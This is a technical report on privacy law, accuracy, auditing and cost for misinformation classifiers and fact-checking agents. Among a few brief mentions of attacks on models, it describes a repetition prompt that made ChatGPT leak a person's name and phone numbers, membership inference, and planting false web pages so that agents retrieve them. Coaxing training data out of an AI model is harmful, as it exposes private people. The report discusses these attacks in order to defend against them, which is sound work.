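Data protection law may still apply after the training posts are deleted, because a model can retain information from them. According to Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract data about the people in the training set, directly or by statistical inference, and that ordinary queries could reveal such data. Regulators decide case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

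A model that writes text can visibly fail this test. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an attack in which a researcher told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model printed a person's name and telephone numbers.

A small classifier that outputs one score has fewer ways to reveal its training data, so its developers probably have a better case that it is anonymous, but they still need evidence. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's scores to work out whether a particular post was in its training data. If the training posts labelled false came from a known source, a successful attack would reveal that someone had classed the author's post as misinformation. A system like Li and Yu's looks up similar posts in a stored collection at every check, so anonymous weights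 would not make the whole system anonymous.

The opinion is also relevant to agents, because other companies trained the agents' backbone models on personal data. When a controller deploys a non-anonymous model that another controller developed, regulators should consider whether the deployer checked that the developer had processed the data lawfully. The deployer should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement, in as much depth as the risk requires. "No training data" therefore means only that the agent's owner collected none. The question of whether the developer processed data lawfully also arises for a classifier built on a ready-made encoder such as CLIP.

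If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the EDPB considers that unlawful processing during training should not affect the model's later operation. The posts that users submit remain subject to the GDPR. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the EDPB's opinion excludes special categories of data, so it does not settle how to treat health or political data.

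### One photograph and three systems

Suppose someone forwards a photograph of a woman in a wheelchair to a fact-checking service run by a company in the EU. The caption reads, "Anna Berg, a teacher in our town, can't walk since her flu jab." Berg is a private person who has never posted about her health. The GDPR applies to the company, but not to people who share such a message for purely personal purposes.

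A CLIP-based classifier on the company's own server scores the picture and caption, so no other company needs to receive them. The company can delete the post straight after scoring it. If it keeps the post for retraining, it also needs a justification for that use.

This result depends on the classifier's design. MGCA would disclose Berg's photograph to Baidu and Google, because it relies on outside services for recognition and image search. Face recognition that identifies a person also involves biometric data, which is another special category of data.

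An agent such as DEFAME that uses a hosted model first sends the post to the model provider to plan the check. It then sends a query such as "Anna Berg flu vaccine paralysed" to a search company and the photograph to a reverse image search. The agent sends the pages it retrieves, which may describe Berg, her relatives or other people with the same name, to the model provider for summarising. Because every prompt includes the report so far, a three-round check can disclose the claim to the provider sixteen times.

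If the company runs an open-weight model on its own server, the agent no longer needs a model provider, but the search companies still receive the name, the health claim and the photograph.

| Recipient | Classifier on own server | Agent with hosted model | Agent with local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service itself | Post and score | Post, queries, retrieved pages, report and verdict | Post, queries, retrieved pages, report and verdict |
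| Model provider | Nothing | Post, retrieved material and draft report | Nothing |
| Text search company | Nothing | Name and health claim | Name and health claim |
| Image search company | Nothing | Photograph | Photograph |
| Websites the agent opens | Nothing | Page requests and the server's address | Page requests and the server's address |
| Archive for task training | Posts by many other people | None needed | None needed |

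A search company normally decides for itself how to use the queries it receives, so it is probably a separate controller. Sending it Berg's photograph is then a disclosure that needs its own justification. The service can negotiate a processing contract with a model provider more easily than with a public search engine. That contract should establish:

- how long the provider keeps prompts, pictures and answers;
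- whether it uses them for training or lets staff read them;
- which other companies receive them, and in which countries;
- how it deletes them on request.

For all three systems, the harder problem is that the service needs an exception to the ban on processing health data, and the obvious ones fit badly. Berg has not given explicit consent, and someone else made the claim public. Exceptions for research or a substantial public interest depend on specific legislation. A newspaper might rely on its country's journalism exemption, but an ordinary company may have no clear exception, even if its classifier never sends the photograph anywhere.

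If Berg asks for erasure, the service with the classifier has to search its logs and its training archive. If the model isn't anonymous, the service may have to retrain it to remove the influence of one post. An agent's owner has to find her data in saved reports, queries and copies of web pages, and ask any processor to delete its copies. Saving all search results with each verdict helps to explain errors, but also creates an archive of sensitive material about people who never used the service. The owner can limit this by keeping links and short extracts for routine checks and deleting the full pages after a set period.

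### The pending amendment

As of December 2026, the AI amendment to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 is not in force. The proposed Article 88c would state that companies can process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Member states rejected the article in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They restored it as Article 88bis in the position announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can begin only once Parliament has adopted its position.

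KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the article covers both the development and the operation of AI systems. It would therefore help a company training a classifier and a company running an agent in much the same way. The effect may be small, since companies already rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the addition, according to the slide presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

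Under the Council's text, KIberblick expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* that the company's interest would automatically be presumed to prevail. KIberblick's reading seems more likely, because the article in the Council's text refers to the existing legal basis, which includes that weighing. Relying on the laxer reading would be risky for a company while the wording can still change.

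The Council would allow special categories of personal data in training data only as incidental remnants. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. This exception would help a developer whose news collection happened to mention someone's illness, but would be of little use to one who deliberately collected health rumours. It would also be of little use for checking the caption about Berg, because the caption is not incidental to the check.

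White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the definition of personal data but add rules on pseudonymised data, which has had direct identifiers removed. Such data would not count as personal for an outside recipient who could not identify the person. KIberblick notes that a processor would remain subject to the GDPR in any case, so replacing Berg's name with a code before calling a hosted model would not free the provider from its duties as a processor.

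### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Running the model locally removes one recipient of the data and possibly one transfer abroad. Any loss of accuracy depends on the models available. In Braun and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with the open Llama 4 Scout lowered DEFAME's accuracy by about 12 points on VERITE and 21 on ClaimReview2024+. Those models are now old, so an owner should repeat the comparison with current ones. The owner could also replace outside search with a local copy of published fact-checks, but this would help only with rumours that someone had already checked.

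Redaction removes names, faces and other identifiers before the data leave the server. In Berg's case, the agent could check whether flu vaccines cause paralysis without revealing who she is, but it could not find her own statement about her health. An employee of the checking service could ask her instead, which is less intrusive and more reliable than collecting web pages about her. Blurring her face would protect her in an image search but might prevent the search from finding the original picture.

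A redaction tool can also miss identifiers. Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025), in *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, compared a method based on GPT-4o with two existing tools, Presidio and CASSED, on columns of database tables. CASSED did best on the collection it was trained on, but both CASSED and Presidio did poorly on tables from two public repositories. The GPT-4o method did well on those tables because it also used the names of the other columns. Posts have no column names, so these results don't show how many names a tool would miss in captions. If the GPT-4o method runs on a hosted model, the provider receives the data unredacted.

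Redacting names may have little effect on accuracy when a model judges a claim in general terms. Replacing familiar names with invented ones raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 3 percentage points before Xu and Yan deliberately contaminated the model. Their test does not show how redaction affects accuracy when the name is needed to find evidence about a private person.

Developers of classifiers can replace users' posts with synthetic examples, though this can reduce accuracy. NewsCLIPpings, which recombines published news photographs and captions, contains no posts by ordinary users, although people in the news still appear in it. AITR, which was trained on NewsCLIPpings, missed most of VERITE's miscaptioned pairs because its training data lacked that kind of falsehood. Better synthetic captions might prevent many of these errors.

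Federated training lets several organisations train one classifier without pooling their posts. Each trains a copy on its own server and sends only the changed weights to a coordinator, which averages them. If newsroom A has 3,000 posts and newsroom B has 1,000, the usual average is

w = 0.75 w_A + 0.25 w_B

Under federated training, each newsroom still needs a lawful basis for using its own posts, and the model's weights can reveal information about those posts. Accuracy may fall if one newsroom has mostly health rumours and the other mostly election rumours, because their updates change the weights in conflicting ways. The newsrooms could measure any loss of accuracy by comparing federated and pooled training on a public collection.

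Differential privacy limits how much any one post can affect the trained model. For two training sets D and D′ that differ in one post, and any set S of possible models, the training procedure M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If an attacker thinks Berg's post is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, seeing a model trained with ε = 1 can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most 2.7:1, a probability of 73 percent. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000:1, which guarantees very little. The guarantee is also weaker for someone who wrote several training posts, because k posts together are protected only at the level of kε.

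To achieve this, the training program usually caps the influence of each post on a weight update and adds random noise. This method satisfies a slightly weaker version of the formula, which allows a small probability of failure. For a given noise setting, doubling the number of posts in a batch halves the noise in the average update, so small collections lose more accuracy. AMG has 3,532 training posts, and accuracy would probably fall most on its rarest types of fake. Sadeddine and colleagues confirm that differential privacy can reduce accuracy but give no figure for fact-checking. Differential privacy also protects only the training data. Neither it nor federated training would stop an agent from sending Berg's photograph to a search company.

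### What a detector loses without user data

Detectors that analyse how a post spreads need the most personal data, because every check uses data about the people who commented on or shared the post as well as its author. In *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested five prompted language models on such data and compared them with Bi-GCN, a trained detector that analyses the text, the comments and the network of replies and shares.

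The table also includes LLaMA2-7B, a language model fine-tuned with and without user data. The figures are accuracy percentages. "Text" means the post alone, and "user data" means comments, with or without the network. For the prompted models, each figure is the best result from any model and prompt.

| Collection | Bi-GCN | Prompted, text | Prompted, user data | Fine-tuned, text | Fine-tuned, user data |
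|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 82.3 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Twitter, COVID-19 | 77.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| CED (Weibo) | 93.5 | 62.1 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 89.4 |
| Weibo, COVID-19 | 91.6 | 61.5 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| PHEME | 81.5 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 83.2 | 87.8 |

Bi-GCN beat the best prompted model by 13 to 23 percentage points. Much of this gap reflects training, since the fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, using only the text, beat Bi-GCN on PHEME. The gap does not measure the value of user data, because the best prompted results also used comments or the network.

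Comparing columns for the same kind of model is more informative. User data raised the best accuracy from prompting by 3 to 18 points, although taking the best of many prompts probably exaggerates the gain. For the fine-tuned model, user data raised accuracy by up to 5 points on three collections and lowered it by 3 to 5 points on the other two. Chen and colleagues did not test Bi-GCN without user data, so how much accuracy it would lose is unknown.

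The prompted models were GPT-3.5 and open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, and none could search the web. Some could not take in all the comments. Vicuna, for example, accepted only 4,096 tokens, while posts in the Twitter COVID-19 collection came with about 79,000 tokens of text on average. Current models accept far more text, and an agent can look for evidence elsewhere, so the loss from not using user data may now be smaller.

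Generated comments may replace some of the real ones. Chen and colleagues also tested GenFEND, which uses a language model to write reactions from different kinds of imaginary user. It was 1 to 4 points more accurate than Bi-GCN on four datasets and 5 points less accurate on CED. On PHEME, it was more accurate but had a lower macro-F1 (0.698 against 0.797), because it did worse on one of the classes. A developer who wants to collect real comments should first train the same classifier without comments and with generated ones. If the difference in accuracy is small, collecting real comments will be hard to defend as necessary.

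## How agents reach wrong verdicts and how to catch them

An agent checks a claim in several steps, and a mistake in an early step often carries through to the verdict. Braun and colleagues examined 119 claims from VERITE and ClaimReview2024+ that DEFAME had apparently labelled wrongly. DEFAME most often confused similar labels, such as "refuted" and "misleading". In other cases it missed the evidence, reasoned badly or gave its verdict too early, and in several the label in the test data was wrong. Braun and colleagues don't report how many errors each cause produced, so it's unclear which fix would help most.

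### Poor queries and blocked pages

A query can return accurate but irrelevant pages. For the post about the littered festival, a text search for Thunberg's speech would probably confirm the speech without dating the photograph. An agent that stopped there could label a false caption "supported". Readers can spot this error because the agent's report lists no search for the photograph.

Blocked pages are harder to notice. DEFAME skips websites that forbid automated access, including Facebook, X, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and Pinterest, where many false posts circulate. It also skips irs.gov, the US tax authority's site, which would be useful for checking claims about American taxes.

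One failed check concerned a hurricane rumour about sharks on power lines. According to Snopes, the material came from a news video on YouTube. DEFAME could open neither site, because YouTube was on the list and Braun and colleagues had blocked Snopes for the test. When they used DEFAME's search tools by hand, they found only blocked or unrelated pages, so a better query would not have helped. An agent's report should distinguish searches that found nothing from pages the agent could not open, because a blocked page is not evidence against a claim.

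### Unreliable sources

DEFAME relies on variety among its sources and on the search engine's ranking, not on reliability ratings for websites. People can mislead an agent by planting false content on pages it is likely to retrieve.

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much work machine-written misinformation creates for fact-checkers. They had seven language models produce 5,880 articles on 60 topics, some invented and others distorted versions of real articles. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the usable articles with web search. The invented ones often combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with experts who do not exist. An agent that only confirms the institution is real would miss the fabrication, so agents also have to search for the person and the statement.

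Distorted articles are hard to detect because most of their statements can be true. In one group, the agent found support for 83 percent of the claims, about 14 percentage points less than in the original articles. An agent that averages its findings over an article could easily judge a distorted one to be accurate, so it should check the central claim separately.

Checking some claims would have required an expert or unpublished data. Checking an article cost an estimated 17.9 US cents on average, compared with 1.5 cents to generate it. Of this, 11.5 cents went on four to five searches at 2.5 cents each. For the cheapest generator, checking cost 169 times as much as writing. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the agent's findings were correct, so their results concern the burden of checking more than its accuracy.

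### Early verdicts and wrong test labels

In another failed check, the caption said a photograph showed the Air Force Officers' Spouses' Club on 24 April 2018. DEFAME found that a photograph of the club from that day existed and answered "supported". It had not compared that photograph with the one in the post, and the two were different. Because DEFAME stops at its first definite verdict, no later round could correct the mistake. Requiring the agent to compare the two images before it accepts a match would address this kind of error.

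Some of an agent's apparent errors are correct verdicts scored against wrong labels. Braun and colleagues inspected 20 of DEFAME's apparent errors on VERITE and found three wrong labels. Two of these were swapped labels for the same crowd photograph. VERITE marks it as genuine for a religious event in South Africa in 2014 and as out of context for the "Area 51 raid" of 2019, but CBS News and other sources place it at the raid.

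If 15 percent of DEFAME's errors on VERITE were of this kind, its true-or-false accuracy would rise from 83.9 to about 86.3 percent. This rough estimate is based on 20 claims and does not count cases in which DEFAME agreed with a wrong label. Labels can also become outdated. MOCHEG includes a claim that a company is developing a chicken nugget grown from feather cells, labelled "not enough information" because nobody knew when it would go on sale. Laboratory-grown meat has since reached the market in some countries.

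### Larger models and more roles on fixed evidence

When an agent searches for its own evidence, it is hard to tell whether an error came from the search or from how the agent read the results. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the search by giving every system the same packet of evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each packet mixed the annotators' answers with passages about other claims.

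The study compared three ways to use more computing on a claim: a larger model, a majority vote over five readings by the same model with the passages in a different order each time, and a "Tribunal". In the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim. An auditor judges what each quotation establishes without seeing which side it was meant to support, and a program derives the verdict. If no quotation passes, the Tribunal abstains.

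In the table, 9B means nine billion parameters. A definite verdict is any verdict other than "not enough information", which was the correct answer for 45 of the claims.

| System | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Accuracy of definite verdicts | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one reading | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one reading | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
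| Gemma 4 31B, one reading | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Qwen 9B Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Qwen 9B, with the Tribunal's verdict where it gave one | 195 | Not given | Not given | About 21,000 |

The larger models did worse mainly because they abstained more often. One claim named two men and said they were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B and Gemma models answered "not enough information". Their stricter reading is defensible because the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed that prompt with the 9B model, and they ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning switched off. The result therefore doesn't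 show that larger models are generally worse, but it is a good reason to test one before paying for it.

The vote and the Tribunal's corrections each added about three percentage points and used roughly five times the tokens. The Tribunal also provides quotations that a person can inspect, but it replaced seven of the 9B model's correct verdicts with wrong ones.

A second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The 27B Qwen model and Gemma come from different companies, but they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. In the Tribunal, using Gemma as the auditor did not make its errors more independent of the Qwen model's.

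Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' answers, leaving only passages about other claims. The 9B model still gave definite verdicts on 43 claims, the 27B model on 21 and the 9B Tribunal on 38. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the Tribunal relied on a passage about an unrelated story from "a prank website called React 365". The quotation was genuine and the auditor approved it, so the Tribunal marked the claim as refuted. Someone has to read what the passage is about to catch this error, because checking that the quotation exists cannot reveal it.

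### Political claims and curated evidence

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked by October 2024. The models chose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answered "not enough information". In some tests they also received summaries of the six PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim. The table shows macro-F1 over the six labels.

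| Model | Alone | With web search | With summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Three of the four models built for step-by-step reasoning scored higher than comparable standard models, but only by 0.06 on average, and the fourth scored lower. Web search helped the GPT models a great deal, partly because they cited the matching PolitiFact article for about 45 percent of the claims. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so a model with a search feature may not use it.

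The models scored highly with summaries, but they mostly had to recognise the claim and copy the label. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98 percent of the claims. The scores are strong evidence for connecting an agent to a database of existing fact-checks, but they don't show how well a model weighs curated evidence on a claim that nobody has checked. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

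DeVerna and colleagues also examined the websites that the GPT models cited. Most had high reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. Even with PolitiFact excluded, the cited sites tended to be ones that Democrats shared on Twitter more than Republicans did. This measures a site's audience and does not establish that its pages or the resulting verdicts were biased. Still, an agent that checks political claims should show its sources so that readers can judge the selection.

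### Correct verdicts from weak checks

A model can give the correct label even when it has checked the claim poorly. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well 16 models split a claim into parts, extracted evidence and justified the verdict. They used 400 complex claims and had a panel of four language models choose the better of two anonymous outputs about 13,000 times.

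Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest verdict accuracy, at 66.5 percent, but ranked fourth for the whole process. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with only 55.1 percent accuracy. The panel agreed with human judges on 75 of 100 sampled comparisons, so small differences in rank mean little. The search test was also narrow, because each model received only the title and snippet of the first Google result.

All 16 models gave the correct verdict on 85 of the claims. When another model rewrote these claims to mean the opposite, average accuracy fell to 68 percent. Some decline was likely, because Lin and colleagues had selected only claims that every model got right, and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. But a system that interprets its evidence correctly should usually reverse its verdict when the claim is reversed, so reversing claims is an easy way to test any agent.

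An agent's written explanation may not reveal why a check went wrong. Turpin and colleagues (2023), cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, showed that a model's explanation can omit what determined its answer. A developer can test for this by removing the passage that the explanation relies on and running the model again. If the verdict stays the same and the remaining passages do not support it, the verdict probably came from something else, such as information the model memorised in training.

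### When an agent should abstain

Evaluating a system that may abstain requires two measures, because the system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest claims. Coverage is the share of claims on which it gives a definite verdict. Accuracy on answered claims is the share of those verdicts that are correct.

Two Qwen models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested on 300 claims show the trade-off between coverage and errors. The 9B model gave definite verdicts on 203 claims (68 percent coverage), of which 153 were right and 50 wrong. The 27B model gave definite verdicts on 146 claims (49 percent coverage), of which 118 were right and 28 wrong. The larger model therefore gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts, but also 35 fewer correct ones.

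Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong verdict costs w points. The models are equally useful when

153 − 50w = 118 − 28w

which gives w = 35 ÷ 22, or about 1.6. If a wrong verdict does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the larger model is the better choice. A newsroom should also count the work of checking the unanswered claims by hand, which would be 97 with the smaller model and 154 with the larger one.

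Offering the label "not enough information" may not stop models from giving a definite verdict without the evidence they need. In the PolitiFact test, models often did this when the matching summary was missing from the six they received.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use two measurements to decide when a model needs to search. Certainty compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words for "true" and "false":

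certainty = |p(true) − p(false)|

With probabilities of 0.15 and 0.80, certainty is 0.65. If the two most likely words mean the same verdict, the program sets certainty to 1.

For consistency, the model explains the claim once on the assumption that it is true and once on the assumption that it is false. A separate model estimates how likely the explanations are to contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average estimate. A model that knows Australia's capital will name Canberra under both assumptions, so its consistency is high. The two measurements determine the next step:

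- **Both high:** the model answers without searching.
- **High certainty, low consistency:** it searches for the point on which its explanations disagree most.
- **Low certainty, high consistency:** it works out what information is missing and searches for that.
- **Both low:** it searches in several rounds and reviews the evidence after each.

With GPT-4o on HoVER, a collection of claims that take several linked facts to check, this method reached an F1 of 0.76 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones. FIRE, which asks the model how confident it is, reached 0.66 and 0.39. The combined measurement also predicted accuracy better. For GPT-4o mini on HoVER, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy fell from 39 to 21 percentage points, which is still too large to treat the score as a probability.

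The first route, answering without a search, is risky for news because a model can be certain and consistent about a fact that has changed since its training. Readers also get no source to check. A developer could require a search for every recent claim and then use the measurements to decide which verdicts to withhold, but Wang and colleagues did not test this use.

### What readers do with machine verdicts

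An explanation can make a wrong verdict more harmful. Pavlíček and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2024. Si, Goyal and colleagues found that readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing. Retrieved passages were safer. In the other experiment, run by the same group as the PolitiFact study, fact-checks by a language model did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. An "unsure" answer also affected readers, so an agent that abstains should give its reason and any evidence it has found.

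*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers. They showed 291 people in the United States simulated posts with a verdict attributed to either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some participants saw contradicting evidence, some a note about suspicious wording, and some no explanation.

People trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall. They trusted AI more to spot warning signs in the wording and trusted humans more to piece evidence together. They preferred any explanation to none. The experiment measured trust, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped people reach correct conclusions. Because readers prefer to have an explanation, a publisher should check explanations as carefully as labels.

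### Auditing an agent

An audit should cover the evidence and the agent's stability as well as the final labels. The first two steps below need only the agent's saved reports and someone able to check claims, while the other three also require running the agent again:

1. **Sample every kind of verdict.** Draw at random from each label, including abstentions, and weight the results by how common each label is. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's verdicts are "supported" and 20 percent "refuted", and the auditor finds 2 errors among 50 of the first and 10 among 50 of the second. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 percent, although 12 of the 100 sampled verdicts were wrong.
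2. **Open the cited pages.** The auditor should read each passage before looking at the verdict and note whether it concerns the same event, person, date and picture. For every error, the auditor records the first step that went wrong. For every abstention, a short independent search shows whether the agent missed available evidence.
3. **Repeat the runs.** Run each sampled claim five times on the same saved evidence, changing only the order of the passages. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the five readings agreed on only 200 of 300 claims. Then repeat the check with live searches to see how much the retrieved pages add to the variation. Verdicts that change between runs should go to a person.
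4. **Try to provoke errors.** Replace the evidence with passages about other claims, which should normally make the agent abstain, and reverse the meaning of some claims, which should reverse their verdicts.
5. **Retest when a hosted model changes.** DeVerna and colleagues warn that results may change when a provider updates its model. After every announced update, rerun the same set of older claims that serves to test new prompts and tools. Do this at regular intervals in between as well, in case the provider changes something without notice, and add recent claims each time to limit contamination.

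## Cost, delay and systems that combine the two

Checking a post with an agent can cost more than a thousand times as much as scoring it with a small classifier, and it takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second. A large platform therefore can't run an agent on every post, but it can use a classifier to choose which posts the agent checks. Developers can also give an agent trained detectors as tools, or train the agent itself so that a small, cheap model can replace a large one.

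### What one check costs

Braun and colleagues measured DEFAME's running time and cost per claim on VERITE. Web and image searches added less than one cent to the model charges below.

| System | Time per claim | Model charges |
|---|---|---|
| DEFAME with GPT-4o | 4 min 14 s | 13 cents |
| DEFAME with GPT-4o, no develop stage | 1 min 56 s | 10 cents |
| DEFAME with GPT-4o, every tool once | 5 min 11 s | 14 cents |
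| DEFAME with GPT-4o mini | 3 min 13 s | Under 1 cent |
| DEFAME with Llama 4 Scout | 18 min 2 s | None (own server) |
| GPT-4o alone | 6 s | Under 1 cent |

The times are approximate because other programs were running on the same machines, but leaving out the develop stage, in which the model reasons from the evidence, appears to halve the delay and reduce accuracy by less than three points. For comparison, Braun and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional needs about a working day to debunk a claim and write the article.

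Whether 13 cents per check is good value depends on how much of the relevant information the backbone learned in training. On VERITE, DEFAME was 5.2 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o alone, so each additional correct verdict cost about $0.13 ÷ 0.052 = $2.50. On the newer claims in ClaimReview2024+, DEFAME was 34.5 points more accurate, so each additional correct verdict cost about 38 cents if a check costs the same there.

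Model prices have changed since those tests. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 prices for their 2026 estimates. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026), a study of small models that filter documents for larger ones, lists prices for four open models. The last column below applies these prices to DEFAME's average of 48,000 input tokens and 921 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per check |
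|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 15.8 cents |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $0.29 | $2.50 | 1.6 cents |
| Gemma 4 12B | $0.10 | $0.30 | 0.5 cents |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | $0.08 | $0.13 | 0.4 cents |
| Gemma 4 E4B | $0.02 | $0.10 | 0.1 cents |

Nobody has published DEFAME's accuracy with these models, and a model that reasons at length would write more than 921 tokens. But the table shows that with a cheap model, search can be the largest expense. Huang and colleagues assumed 2.5 cents per search, which comes to 5.5 cents for DEFAME's average of 2.2 searches. Braun and colleagues paid less than a fifth of that with other providers, so search prices are worth comparing as carefully as model prices. For text-only claims, Putta and colleagues put the cost of ClaimCheck at about one cent per claim, compared with three cents for GPT-4o with built-in web search.

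The same prices give a cautious upper estimate of a small classifier's cost. GPT-4o on its own processed about 2,200 input tokens per VERITE claim and generated 67 output tokens. At the price of Gemma 4 E4B, the same number of tokens would cost 0.005 cents per post, or about $51 per million posts. A CLIP-based classifier is much smaller and generates no text, so it should cost less on a busy server. The calculations below assume 0.01 cents per post to leave room for other expenses.

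A small classifier is cheap mainly because it is small and answers in one step, and training alone does not make a system as cheap. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes a language model trained to check text, which cost a third to a sixth as much as the best closed models. It still took 34 to 38 seconds per item on long documents, compared with about 50 for the closed models.

A more expensive method may not be more accurate either. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests programs that check whether citations are genuine. Language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools, and agents cost two to five times as much again "without proportional gains". One rule-based tool did about as well as the language models. Citations are easier to look up than news, but some posts also need only a simple check. A fixed program that runs a reverse image search and compares dates might expose the post about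 the littered festival for the price of one search.

### A million posts a day

At 13 cents each, checking a million posts a day with DEFAME would cost $130,000 a day, or about $47 million a year. The number of checks running at once is the rate of arrival multiplied by the average time per check:

(1,000,000 ÷ 86,400) × 254 seconds ≈ 2,940

If the number of posts doubles in the busiest hour, the system must run about 5,900 checks at once or let a queue build up. With GPT-4o alone, it would need to run about 70. With Llama 4 Scout, it would need to run about 12,500 at the speed Braun and colleagues measured, although they had done little to make the model faster.

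A system's owner should record both the median and the mean time per check. The median better describes a typical wait, because a few failed and repeated requests can take very long and raise the mean, which is why *HALLMARK* uses the median. The mean is needed to work out how much capacity the system needs, because slow checks use capacity too.

Methods such as AgentM3D's early stopping shorten individual checks, but the agent still has to run one on every post. Braun and colleagues conclude that a platform would have to filter claims before sending them to DEFAME.

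### A classifier as a filter

In a filter, or cascade, a classifier scores every post and passes only the suspicious ones to the agent. Let c₁ be the cost of scoring a post, c₂ the cost of an agent check, and p the share of posts passed on. The average cost per post is then

c₁ + p × c₂

The share p depends on the filter's errors. If a share q of all posts is false, and the filter passes on a share r of the false posts and a share f of the true ones, then

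p = q × r + (1 − q) × f

The system catches a false post only if the filter passes it on and the agent then recognises it:

share of false posts caught = r × (agent's recall on the false posts it receives)

Suppose that 5 percent of a million daily posts are false, and that the filter passes on 90 percent of the false posts and 10 percent of the true ones. This sends the agent 45,000 false posts and 95,000 true ones, so p is 0.14. Suppose also that the agent recognises 85 percent of the false posts it receives and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones.

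| Per day | Agent on every post | Filter, then agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 1,000,000 | 140,000 |
| Cost | $130,000 | $18,300 |
| Checks running at once | 2,940 | 412 |
| False posts caught, of 50,000 | 42,500 | 38,250 |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 95,000 | 9,500 |

The filter saves 86 percent of the cost but misses 4,250 false posts that the agent would have caught. It also prevents most of the false alarms, because a true post is now flagged only if both systems misclassify it. With the filter, 80 percent of the flagged posts are false, compared with 31 percent without it.

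These results assume that the agent is as accurate on the posts it receives as on posts in general. But the two systems may share weaknesses. For example, both might misclassify true reports written in a sensational style, and the agent would then wrongly flag more than 10 percent of the true posts it receives.

The filter also limits what the agent can catch. AITR recognised only about 10 percent of the miscaptioned pairs in VERITE. With AITR as the filter, an agent that recognised 85 percent of such pairs would catch about 8.5 percent of them, and even a perfect agent would catch only about 10 percent. An owner should therefore measure the filter's recall separately for each type of falsehood.

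Lowering the filter's threshold catches more false posts, but each additional one costs more to catch. Suppose a lower threshold raises r from 90 to 95 percent and f from 10 to 25 percent. The agent then receives 2,500 more false posts and 142,500 more true ones, which costs another $18,850 a day. It catches 2,125 more false posts, at almost $9 each, compared with the average of 48 cents in the table. That may still be worth paying for health rumours, so a platform could set a lower threshold for them than for celebrity gossip.

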